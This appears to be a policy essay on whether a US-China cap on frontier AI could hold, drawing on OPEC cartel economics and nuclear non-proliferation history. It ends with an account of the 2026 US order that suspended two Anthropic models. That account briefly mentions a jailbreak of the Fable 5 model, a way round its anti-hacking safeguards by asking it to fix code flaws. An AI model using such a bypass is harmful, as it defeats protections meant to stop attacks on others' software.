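The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that fear of ASI would motivate the agreement. It assumes that the two leading powers are already very alarmed and that other governments will join once they understand the risks better. Barnett similarly reasons that leaders frightened enough to stop their own developers would probably be frightened enough to use force to stop other people's. Both conclusions follow if the two powers are acting out of fear, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown such fear. If they limited AI for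 commercial or military advantage, other governments would have little reason to share the burden and good reason to suspect a cartel.

The treaty might also fail even if nearly every state joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that four countries outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, one of which had left it, acquired nuclear weapons, and that their own treaty could not survive even one equivalent case. The few states most likely to stay out are the ones with money, engineers and energy. Some of them might have nuclear weapons or an alliance with the United States, and a strike on a data centre in such a country is hard to imagine. Scher and colleagues also say that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other states with substantial resources would join only if the treaty suited their interests.

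The terms are poor for those states. They would have to give up frontier development, admit American and Chinese inspectors and accept amendments they could not vote on, in return for chips they could use mainly to run existing models. A seat on the Executive Council would be the obvious improvement, and the draft allows for one. But each new member would have a veto over the thresholds, the inspections and every change to the treaty, and the draft is meant to keep the Council small so that it can react quickly when the technology changes.

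## OPEC and the oil producers outside it

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 and has never included every oil producer. Few cartels have lasted so long alongside outside producers. The United States, Britain, Norway and Mexico have all sold oil from outside OPEC, and its members now pump about a third of the world's crude. Even so, OPEC has moved the world price many times, and its members were still arguing over quotas in late November 2026.

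### How outsiders limit what a cartel can charge

A cartel that controls only part of the supply can choose its price, but the outsiders then decide how much it sells. At any price, they produce as much as they profitably can, and the cartel supplies the rest. In the model that d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) set out in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, the cartel therefore acts as a monopolist over whatever demand the outsiders leave:

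Cartel's sales = D(p) − S(p)

Here D(p) is total demand at price p, and S(p) is what all the outsiders together supply at that price. A price rise costs the cartel sales in two ways, because customers buy less and outsiders produce more. Let e be the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent, f the percentage by which the outsiders' supply rises, and s the cartel's share of the market. The elasticity of demand for the cartel's own output follows from the equation above:

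E = e/s + ((1 − s)/s) × f

The first term reflects the cartel absorbing the whole fall in world demand, so a cartel with half the market loses twice as large a percentage of its sales as the market does. The second term reflects the outsiders' extra output, which also displaces the cartel's sales. This loss is larger relative to the cartel's sales when its market share is smaller.

A profit-maximising cartel sets its price so that the markup, the share of the price above the cost of producing one more barrel, equals 1/E, where E is the elasticity of demand for the cartel's oil. Suppose the elasticity of world demand, e, is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply from producers outside the cartel, f, is 0.6. With 50 percent of the market, the cartel faces an elasticity of 1.6, and its most profitable markup is about 63 percent of the price. With 30 percent, the elasticity is about 3.1 and the markup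 falls to 33 percent. If an extra barrel costs $10 to produce, the most profitable price drops from about $27 to $15.

The outsiders' response matters as much as the cartel's share. The next table keeps e at 0.5 and varies f.

| Outsiders' supply response (f) | Best markup with 50% of the market | Best markup with 30% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (outsiders can barely expand) | 91% | 53% |
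| 0.6 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 (outsiders expand easily) | 17% | 8% |

For oil, f starts small and grows. In the first year after a price rise, a producer outside the cartel can do little except pump more from its existing wells, but within ten years it can find and develop new fields. The cartel can therefore charge more in the short run than it can sustain later.

### Who gains by joining and who gains by leaving

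An outsider sells at the cartel's raised price without having to limit its own output, so it earns more than a member of the same size. The economist George Stigler remarked that firms will offer the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation", and the same is true of a cartel. This seems to imply that every member should leave.

D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that this reasoning is incomplete, because a member's departure also lowers the price. They call a cartel stable if it meets two conditions. No member can gain by leaving, and no outsider can gain by joining. If πd(k) is a member's profit in a cartel of k firms and πc(k) is an outsider's profit alongside it, the conditions are:

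πc(k − 1) ≤ πd(k)

πd(k + 1) ≤ πc(k)

Economists have proved that a stable cartel always exists in an industry with a finite number of identical firms. If the firms are so small and numerous that one departure does not affect the price, no cartel is stable.

But a stable cartel may achieve very little. In their worked example, only a cartel of three firms is stable, no matter how many other firms there are. If there are ten firms, a cartel of all ten would raise the price by a third, but any member could then increase its profit by about 18 percent by leaving. The stable cartel of three raises the price by only about 2 percent. Its members' profits also rise by about 2 percent, while the profits of the seven firms outside it rise by nearly 5 percent.

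Washington and Beijing are closer to this example than to an industry of tiny firms. If either resumed unrestricted development or sales, the restriction would largely end, so neither could leave and still profit from the other's restraint. A middle power could stay out without affecting the restriction much at first, and its AI developers would gain the customers the agreement excludes. The model gives some reason to expect an agreement between the two largest suppliers to hold while most others stay outside. But it assumes identical firms that care only about profit and choose only once. A smaller country's AI capacity may also grow.

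### From the first price rise to the collapse of 1986

The price of oil more than tripled between 1973 and 1974, around the time of the Arab oil embargo, and OPEC lost very little as a result. According to *OPEC and Oil Prices* (1986), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, OPEC's share of world crude production fell only from 53 percent in 1973 to 47 percent in 1978, and its output fell by 4 percent. Its export revenue in 1977 was six times the 1972 level.

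A second round of increases took the average price from $13 in 1978 to $33 in 1982. This time both customers and producers outside OPEC responded. World demand for refined products fell by 7.1 percent in 1980 and again in 1982, and a rising dollar made oil even more expensive in other currencies. Producers outside OPEC added 5.6 million barrels a day between 1979 and 1985, according to *How Effective Is OPEC*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT. Much of this came from the North Sea and Mexico, but the small producers Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman also doubled their combined output over the same years, to 3 million barrels a day.

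Economists disagree about how much of the new supply was a response to OPEC's prices. FRBSF attributes an important part of OPEC's losses to fields in North America and the North Sea that would have been unprofitable at lower prices. Adelman (1992), in *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981*, accepts that output grew in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea after 1973, "but not because of the price rise". Oil companies had already found the largest Alaskan field in 1968 and one of the largest British fields in 1970, which supports his view of the 1970s. His point also applies to AI, because third countries are already building data centres and training models without any US-China agreement. Some of the competition that an agreement faced would therefore have come anyway.

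As its market share shrank, OPEC cut production, although the formula would recommend lowering its price. Its output fell from about 30 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 15 million in 1985, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The price of oil and OPEC*. From 1982 it made the cuts through quotas, and Saudi Arabia acted as the swing producer, adjusting its own output to balance the market, according to *OPEC's fading market power*, a history from the Norwegian oil heritage project Industriminne Gullfaks. Other members exceeded their quotas, so Saudi Arabia had to cut more.

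Saudi output fell from over 10 million barrels a day in 1980–81 to 2.3 million in August 1985, according to Oil & Gas 360's *The 1980s*, which cites the US Energy Information Administration. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reports that the country's oil export revenue fell from $113 billion in 1981 to an annual rate of $25 billion by the third quarter of 1985. Saudi Arabia then stopped defending the price and raised production to more than 4 million barrels a day. The price of oil was $30 a barrel in November 1985 and had briefly fallen below $10 by the first week of April 1986.

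The low price hurt producers outside OPEC badly because their oil cost more to produce. American output fell by a third, from 8.68 million barrels a day in 1986 to 5.82 million in 2000, according to World Oil's *Boom to bust*, which also describes a second slump in between. During the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had argued that OPEC's smaller market share did not mean it had lost power, because it had given up the share to defend a particular price. OPEC still had the cheapest oil and 68 percent of the world's proven reserves, about the same proportion as in 1973.

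### Shale, OPEC+ and the departures

Producers outside OPEC gained ground again in the 2010s, when American companies learned to extract oil from shale rock on a large scale and the United States became the world's largest crude producer. OPEC at first refused to cut its output to make room for them, and let the price fall to protect its market share. It had asked non-members to join in production cuts during the slumps of 1986 and 1998–99, and in late 2016 it formed a lasting alliance with Russia and other exporters, now known as OPEC+.

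The alliance broke down in March 2020, when a deal on cuts with Russia collapsed and sent the price into what AOG Digital's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes* calls a tailspin, but the members agreed new cuts the following month. By late 2025 OPEC+ pumped about half of the world's oil, according to Millennium Post's *OPEC+ keeps 2026 oil output unchanged* (2025), close to OPEC's own share in 1978. With the elasticities used above, a cartel with half the market can sustain a markup of 63 percent, while one with 35 percent, OPEC's own recent share, can sustain 39 percent. A cartel can therefore gain a great deal by admitting outsiders, if the enlarged group can agree on who cuts.

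That agreement has been hard to keep. Qatar left OPEC in 2019, and Angola followed in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, according to CursDeGuvernare's *OPEC+ a decis să întrerupă seria de creșteri de producție* (2025), a Romanian news report. On 1 May 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left both OPEC and OPEC+ after nearly six decades. It had planned to raise its capacity from about 3.4 million barrels a day to 5 million by 2027, and quotas would have kept some of that capacity idle, according to Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE's exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Gulf News' *UAE to leave OPEC in major oil policy shift from May 1* (2026), the government spoke of "even greater sacrifices" during its membership and said it would follow its national interest.

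The UAE's choice looks like a failure of the first stability condition, since a member with low costs and spare capacity judged that it would earn more outside. Politics probably contributed. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie pointed to growing tension with Saudi Arabia and called the departure "the most significant fracture" in OPEC's history, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). The departure could reduce OPEC's share of global crude output from 35 to 31 percent, according to American government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). On the same elasticities, a cartel that lost this much share would have to cut its markup from 39 to 34 percent.

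A war with Iran has so far hidden most of the effect, because the Gulf states cannot ship all the oil they are allowed to pump. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was almost $118 a barrel at the end of October, and most Gulf members were producing well below their targets, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). The quotas will be tested when shipping recovers.

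OPEC+ had meanwhile commissioned its first review of members' production capacity, to help set quotas for 2027. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq said its figure of 4.9 million barrels a day was too low and threatened to leave unless its quota rose. On 29 November the ministers postponed the decision on output until June 2027 at the latest, according to *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

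Quotas based on production capacity reward members for building more capacity, which then makes them resent the quota more. An AI agreement that gave each country a computing allowance in proportion to its existing chips would create the same incentive. Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before a prohibition, which would be an early form of this response.

### How long cartels last

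OPEC is only one cartel, and economists have studied many others. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of private cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades. The diamond cartel led by De Beers lasted a century before its first breakdown.

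Entry by new producers was the most common cause of cartel breakdown in the nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined through case studies, ending just over a third of the cartels. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over how to divide the market after conditions changed, ended about a quarter. Cheating, which economic theory treats as the main threat, ended fewer than one in ten. In three larger samples where researchers recorded entry separately, it contributed to between 13 and 26 percent of breakdowns. The danger of entry grows with time, because outsiders have had longer to respond to high prices.

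The cartels that lasted often worked to keep new competitors out. Shipping cartels met some of them with price wars that typically lasted three months and halved the price on the newcomer's routes. Potash producers obtained export tariffs from the state, and citric acid producers obtained protection against cheap imports. American salt producers in the nineteenth century tried one arrangement after another, but opening a new saltworks was too easy, and none lasted more than a year or two.

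These figures may not carry over to governments. Many of the cartels are in the record because prosecutors caught them, and historians tend to choose interesting ones. Levenstein and Suslow also excluded OPEC and other state-run cartels, because governments pursue stability and political influence as well as profit and can enforce agreements in ways that companies cannot. The five-year average therefore doesn't predict how long a treaty would last, but a treaty meant to last for decades, like the MIRI draft, would have to match the most durable cartels in the record.

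Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) bears on how the US and China might enforce an agreement. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may instead be a result of a cartel's trouble, since there are then more cheats to punish. But OPEC's experience fits the finding. Saudi Arabia made other members' cuts for them for years without adequate compensation, and when it finally retaliated, the price collapsed.

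### Where oil and AI part ways

The oil market is a fairly good guide to what would happen if the United States and China withheld frontier models. Developers in third countries would gradually gain customers, as oil producers outside OPEC such as Norway and Mexico did, and the two governments could judge from their remaining market share how well the restriction was still working.

Physical scarcity helped OPEC, but it would not help AI's leaders in the same way. Norway can sell a barrel only once, and its fields eventually run down. D'Aspremont and colleagues note that in models of an exhaustible resource, if all producers start with equal reserves, the outsiders run out first and leave the cartel with a monopoly. An open-weight model does not run out, although customers still need chips to run their copies. For any task that such a model can do, outsiders could probably expand supply much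 faster than oil producers can. In the formula, f would be large, and even a cartel with half the market would have little power over the price.

For frontier models, the leaders have an advantage that OPEC lacked. A third country needs advanced chips to train such a model, and Washington already restricts their sale, whereas Norway could buy drilling rigs without Saudi permission. This keeps f small as long as the excluded countries have no other source of chips. The control has to last, however, and each year of exclusion gives them more time to find or build another source, as OPEC's customers found other oil.

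OPEC could also use its low costs to undercut outside producers, and the leaders in AI could do the same under a capability cap. They could still sell models below the cap, at prices so low that an outsider's developers would struggle to find paying customers. The leaders would lose revenue, as Saudi Arabia did in its price war, and cheap access would make distillation easier. Low prices also would not deter a government that wanted a model for its army and did not care about sales.

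A cap on frontier AI differs most from an oil cartel in how it fails. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from 53 percent in 1973 to about 27 percent in 1985, but it still had enough oil to move the world price. When its pricing collapsed in 1986, its members could negotiate new quotas. Levenstein and Suslow found that many cartels re-form this way and last longer as they gain experience. A single training run can defeat an AI cap, and negotiating new limits would not recall a dangerous model once its weights had spread.

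## Nuclear agreements and the states that stayed out

Nuclear agreements are a closer precedent for a cap on AI than the oil market, because the governments that made them feared nuclear weapons and wanted as few states as possible to have them. Several capable states refused to join. Some agreements survived those refusals with little damage, while in others the outsiders gave a member a reason to leave.

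### A test ban without France or China

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 90 governments had signed by 12 September, according to *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) of that date.

France and China refused to sign. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and Charles de Gaulle was committed to an independent deterrent, as Kennedy acknowledged to reporters early in 1963. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud and exploded its first in October 1964, 14 months after the signing. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

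The three original signatories kept to the ban anyway. They could improve their weapons through underground tests, so other countries' tests put them at little disadvantage, and the treaty still reduced radioactive fallout. The same rule applied to every member, but the two superpowers had already exploded hundreds of bombs, so it restricted them far less than it would have restricted a country that had exploded none.

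### Two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to open its civil nuclear sites to international inspectors. In return, it gained a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), described the five's promise about their weapons as a commitment "to eventually give them up".

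China qualified as a nuclear power under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) through the bomb it had tested in defiance of the test ban, but both China and France stayed out of the treaty until 1992. The NPT now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons.

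The most violent enforcement has been against Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade but says its programme is civilian. AP reports that it has not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Donald Trump said the aim was to stop it building a bomb. The dispute also deadlocked the treaty's review conference in May, the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional issue.

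### The suppliers' rules after India's test

India tested a nuclear device underground in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Canadian materials had made the device possible, and that India had violated a norm and suffered consequences for it (transcript on openparliament.ca). India had not signed the NPT, and the test ban it had signed allowed underground explosions.

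Seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, responded by meeting in London from 1975 to agree on common conditions for exports. Their arrangement became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It limited its members' sales, and the buyers had no vote. France was still outside the NPT, so the group included an important seller that had rejected the treaty.

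The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules made nuclear trade harder for India but did not make it give up its weapons. They also failed to stop Pakistan from building its own. The engineer A. Q. Khan brought designs for uranium centrifuges home from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s, and his agents bought many of the parts from European companies. In 2008 the United States, which by then wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt India from its main restriction. India could then import reactors and fuel for civil use while keeping its weapons. China joined the group in 2004 and has since resisted India's membership.

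### Two-party limits and the missing third country

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. These were ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China was free to build them and built many. In 2007 Washington and Moscow jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but the effort failed. Joining would have required China to give up much of its missile force, while the United States could still have fired similar missiles from ships and aircraft.

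Washington left the treaty in August 2019. It accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Moscow denied, and also complained that China faced no limits. The alleged violation might have ended the treaty by itself, so the case does not prove that China's absence ended it. But the United States has since used its freedom from the treaty's limits against China as well as Russia. In 2024 it sent a launcher for missiles of the range the treaty had banned to the Philippines.

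New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no reply. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source cited in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that by August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

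China replies that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On 19 November Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me". The Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and to stop publishing its size. Including more countries would not necessarily settle the matter, because limiting China would raise the question of limiting India, and limiting India would raise the question of limiting Pakistan.

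Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They announced no limits on their arsenals and no timetable. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That may leave some room for talks.

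The two-party limits lasted as long as they did partly because other countries had far fewer warheads. The United States and Russia still hold about 86 percent of the world's warheads, yet China's much smaller arsenal was enough for Washington to refuse an extension. A US-China cap on AI could become politically impossible to sustain in the same way, long before a third country caught up.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

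At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that without one there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963).

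By 1975 only six states had nuclear weapons, including Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. India had also tested a device. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four in 63 years. South Africa also built a few bombs, but dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991.

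This is the best evidence that a few powers can limit the spread of a dangerous technology. But Kennedy's figure is an imperfect measure of their success, because he was arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. His numbers also resemble estimates of how many states could build a bomb. A speaker in a 1966 UN General Assembly debate thought that ten or fifteen more states could build one without undue economic strain, though some of them may never have wanted to. The same speaker praised Canada and India for voluntarily and permanently renouncing nuclear weapons, but India tested a nuclear device eight years later.

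The nuclear powers were less successful at limiting their own arsenals. According to SIPRI, the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). That increase came before New START expired.

### Why most states held back

One explanation for why many states did not build nuclear weapons is that the United States promised to defend them with its own. But Britain and France had American protection and built weapons anyway.

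After the United States weakened its security guarantee to South Korea by withdrawing about 20,000 troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold finance for South Korean reactors and warned that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976. Taiwan had started its own programme after the Chinese nuclear test of 1964, and gave up extracting plutonium in the 1970s under American pressure. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence that the work had continued, the United States had Taiwan's research reactor shut down.

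Both governments ratified the NPT while these programmes were under way, so the treaty alone did not stop them. The United States could stop them because it provided both governments with defence and much of their nuclear technology. It had no comparable leverage over India or, later, North Korea.

Inspections also help, because a government is more willing to give up a weapon if it can check that its neighbours have done the same. Inspectors can compare a state's declared stock of uranium or plutonium with what they find. They cannot force a government to let them in, as Iran has shown, but a refusal is a warning to other states.

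The effect of promising civil technology is harder to judge. Reactors, fuel and training gave governments something to lose by building a bomb. But the Indian test showed that civil assistance could also help a state build one, and the suppliers' new rules then made the promise less generous. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* sets out the argument that states did not need this incentive to join the treaty. States without nuclear weapons would also be safer if fewer states had them, because there would be less danger of a war starting by accident or of a small power drawing larger ones into a conflict. On this view, the treaty was worth accepting even with discriminatory inspections.

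### India's objection

Indian officials thought a treaty that let five countries keep their nuclear weapons was unjust. In a note of 11 April 1968, *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), the ambassador M. A. Husain listed India's public objections: the draft did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and would impose inspections only on states without the bomb. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that discrimination would "be eliminated and equality between nations re-established" only through disarmament. Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee later quoted her words to the Rajya Sabha (1995), India's upper house.

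India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, rejected the supporters' description of the treaty as an exchange. According to the records of the ENDC, the eighteen-nation committee that negotiated the treaty, he argued that the way to stop the spread of weapons was to stop producing material for them in every country. "Nobody wants any compensation," he said. Indian delegates also used the phrase "atomic apartheid" for an American proposal under which nuclear powers would sell explosions for civil purposes while other countries could not develop their own.

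Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, widened the charge after India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), he argued that the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made five countries' arsenals legitimate "in perpetuity". He wrote that most other countries had a nuclear power to protect them, and that only Africa and southern Asia did not. He asked why deterrence, if it worked in the West, would not work in India.

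The Indian government's private papers show a more calculating approach. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study by an Indian defence institute, finds that officials had decided to reject the treaty before the two superpowers presented their joint draft. Husain thought it would be hard to justify disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised keeping the argument as a reason to refuse. Officials told the delegate at the United Nations to vote for improvements and then say that the improvements did not go far enough. They also told him not to overplay the Chinese nuclear threat, although *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers* (Husain, 1968) added that he should not underplay it either. One reason not to overplay it was that the nuclear powers might respond with better security guarantees, which would have made it harder for India to refuse.

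P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, wrote in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968) that India should judge the treaty, as it judged other political events, "in terms of our own interests". India's complaint about discrimination could still be sincere, because the discrimination directly affected its security. China had attacked India in 1962, and the treaty's cut-off date allowed China to keep its bomb while ruling out an Indian one.

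One reply to India is that the NPT does not grant anyone a permanent right to nuclear weapons, since it obliges the five recognized nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament. The witness in Ottawa made this point but conceded that the negotiations had not happened. A more persuasive reply is that nuclear weapons would have spread further without the treaty. After the 1998 tests in India and Pakistan, the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that other governments might come to see the bomb as a legitimate source of prestige, and that the world could then begin the race it had "narrowly averted in the 1960s". India might still be safer facing a few nuclear powers under an unequal rule than facing twenty under an equal one.

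North Korea is the only new nuclear power since then, so the race has not happened yet. India says it abides by the treaty's objectives but will not join as a non-nuclear state, according to NDTV. The unfairness still matters politically, even to people who accept the reply. The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* argues that many countries will not keep supporting a regime they see as dividing the world into "haves" and "have nots".

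### How much of this applies to AI

A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant that other states have a fair chance of detecting. Even with stolen designs, Pakistan needed about a decade to make the material for a bomb. The design of a frontier model is also useless without the means to train it, but a state that obtained a copy of the trained model could skip the training.

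Governments would have to impose controls earlier, when developers buy chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, so their governments could agree on export conditions, as the nuclear suppliers did. But ordinary businesses use enormous numbers of AI chips, unlike uranium centrifuges, which have few legitimate buyers. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a forbidden training run among many lawful uses of the same chips.

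The nuclear record would also be a poor result for a capability cap, because a cap could fail at the first breach, while non-proliferation can count as a success even with nine nuclear states. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built or tested their first nuclear device since the NPT came into force, which is about one state every 14 years. If outsiders broke an AI cap at the same steady rate, it would have about a 49 percent chance of surviving ten years without a breach and a 12 percent chance of surviving thirty. The calculation is only illustrative, because building a model and building a bomb present different obstacles.

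AI's civil value also changes the bargain. A country could renounce the bomb and still have nuclear power stations, because the weapon has no civil use. With frontier AI, the model that the leading countries might want to withhold is often the one that companies and hospitals want to use. If those countries restricted access, they could offer older models in exchange for restraint, but not the ones most in demand. If they agreed to a cap, they could share everything up to the limit, which is closer to the NPT's original offer.

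An access restriction would also invite a stronger version of India's objection, since the United States and China would keep improving systems they denied to others, without even promising to stop. A cap would be fairer because it would apply to the leaders too. But like the test ban, it would be least of a burden on those who had done the most before it began. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would allow developers to keep using existing models that exceed its ceiling. If the agreement gave special status to states that had already trained such a model by a certain date, as the NPT did for states that had tested a bomb, it would encourage others to train one before that date.

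American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan worked because both depended on the United States and expected it to protect them. Many third countries depend on American chips today, so Washington could probably restrain some of its allies for a time. To make them want their own models less, it would also need to promise them reliable access to American ones. Businesses that use an American model every day would know within hours if Washington cut off their access, whereas an ally can't fully test a nuclear guarantee except in a war.

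## The June 2026 cut-off and the comparison with energy security

In June 2026, businesses outside the United States saw how quickly Washington could cut off their access to an American model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, to stop all foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and they stayed off for nineteen days. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

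Countries that import oil and gas have planned for cut-offs of this kind since 1973. Their experience is a rough guide to what third countries may do about AI, though the comparison fails in a few respects.

### From invitation to refusal in ten days

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It kept the model off general sale because attackers could use the same ability. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, The Free Press Journal reported. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also about to get access,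 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

By the following week Anthropic had two newer models. Fable 5 was generally available, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only a limited group could use it.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix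 its flaws, and that other public models could do the same, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept working. The order named Mythos 5, so partners who still had the earlier Mythos Preview may have kept it.

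On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but left Fable 5 restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. On the same day OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. There were 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. The company described the limit as a government request, while *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says the government "barred" a public release. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", Fortune reported.

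Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* explains, and access returned on 1 July. The government later dropped its limits on OpenAI too. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick's letter allowed the controls to return if "circumstances change".

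OpenAI's release is more likely to be the model for a lasting access restriction. Anthropic had to identify the foreigners among its many existing customers, could not, and cut off everyone. OpenAI started its release with no customers and added approved ones, which is far easier to enforce and does not take a working product away from American companies.

Neither measure could have held back the capability for long. As Washington lifted the controls, a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

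### What other countries did next

Nobody can build a frontier model in nineteen days, and few customers needed one, since most could go back to Anthropic's previous model. The effects are therefore easier to see in governments' later plans than in what they did that month. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe foreign governments as "scrambling to respond". Some want national models, some want to pool their money, and others are looking for a chokepoint in the supply chain, trying to adopt AI faster, or betting on a different technology. Many have not yet taken serious action.

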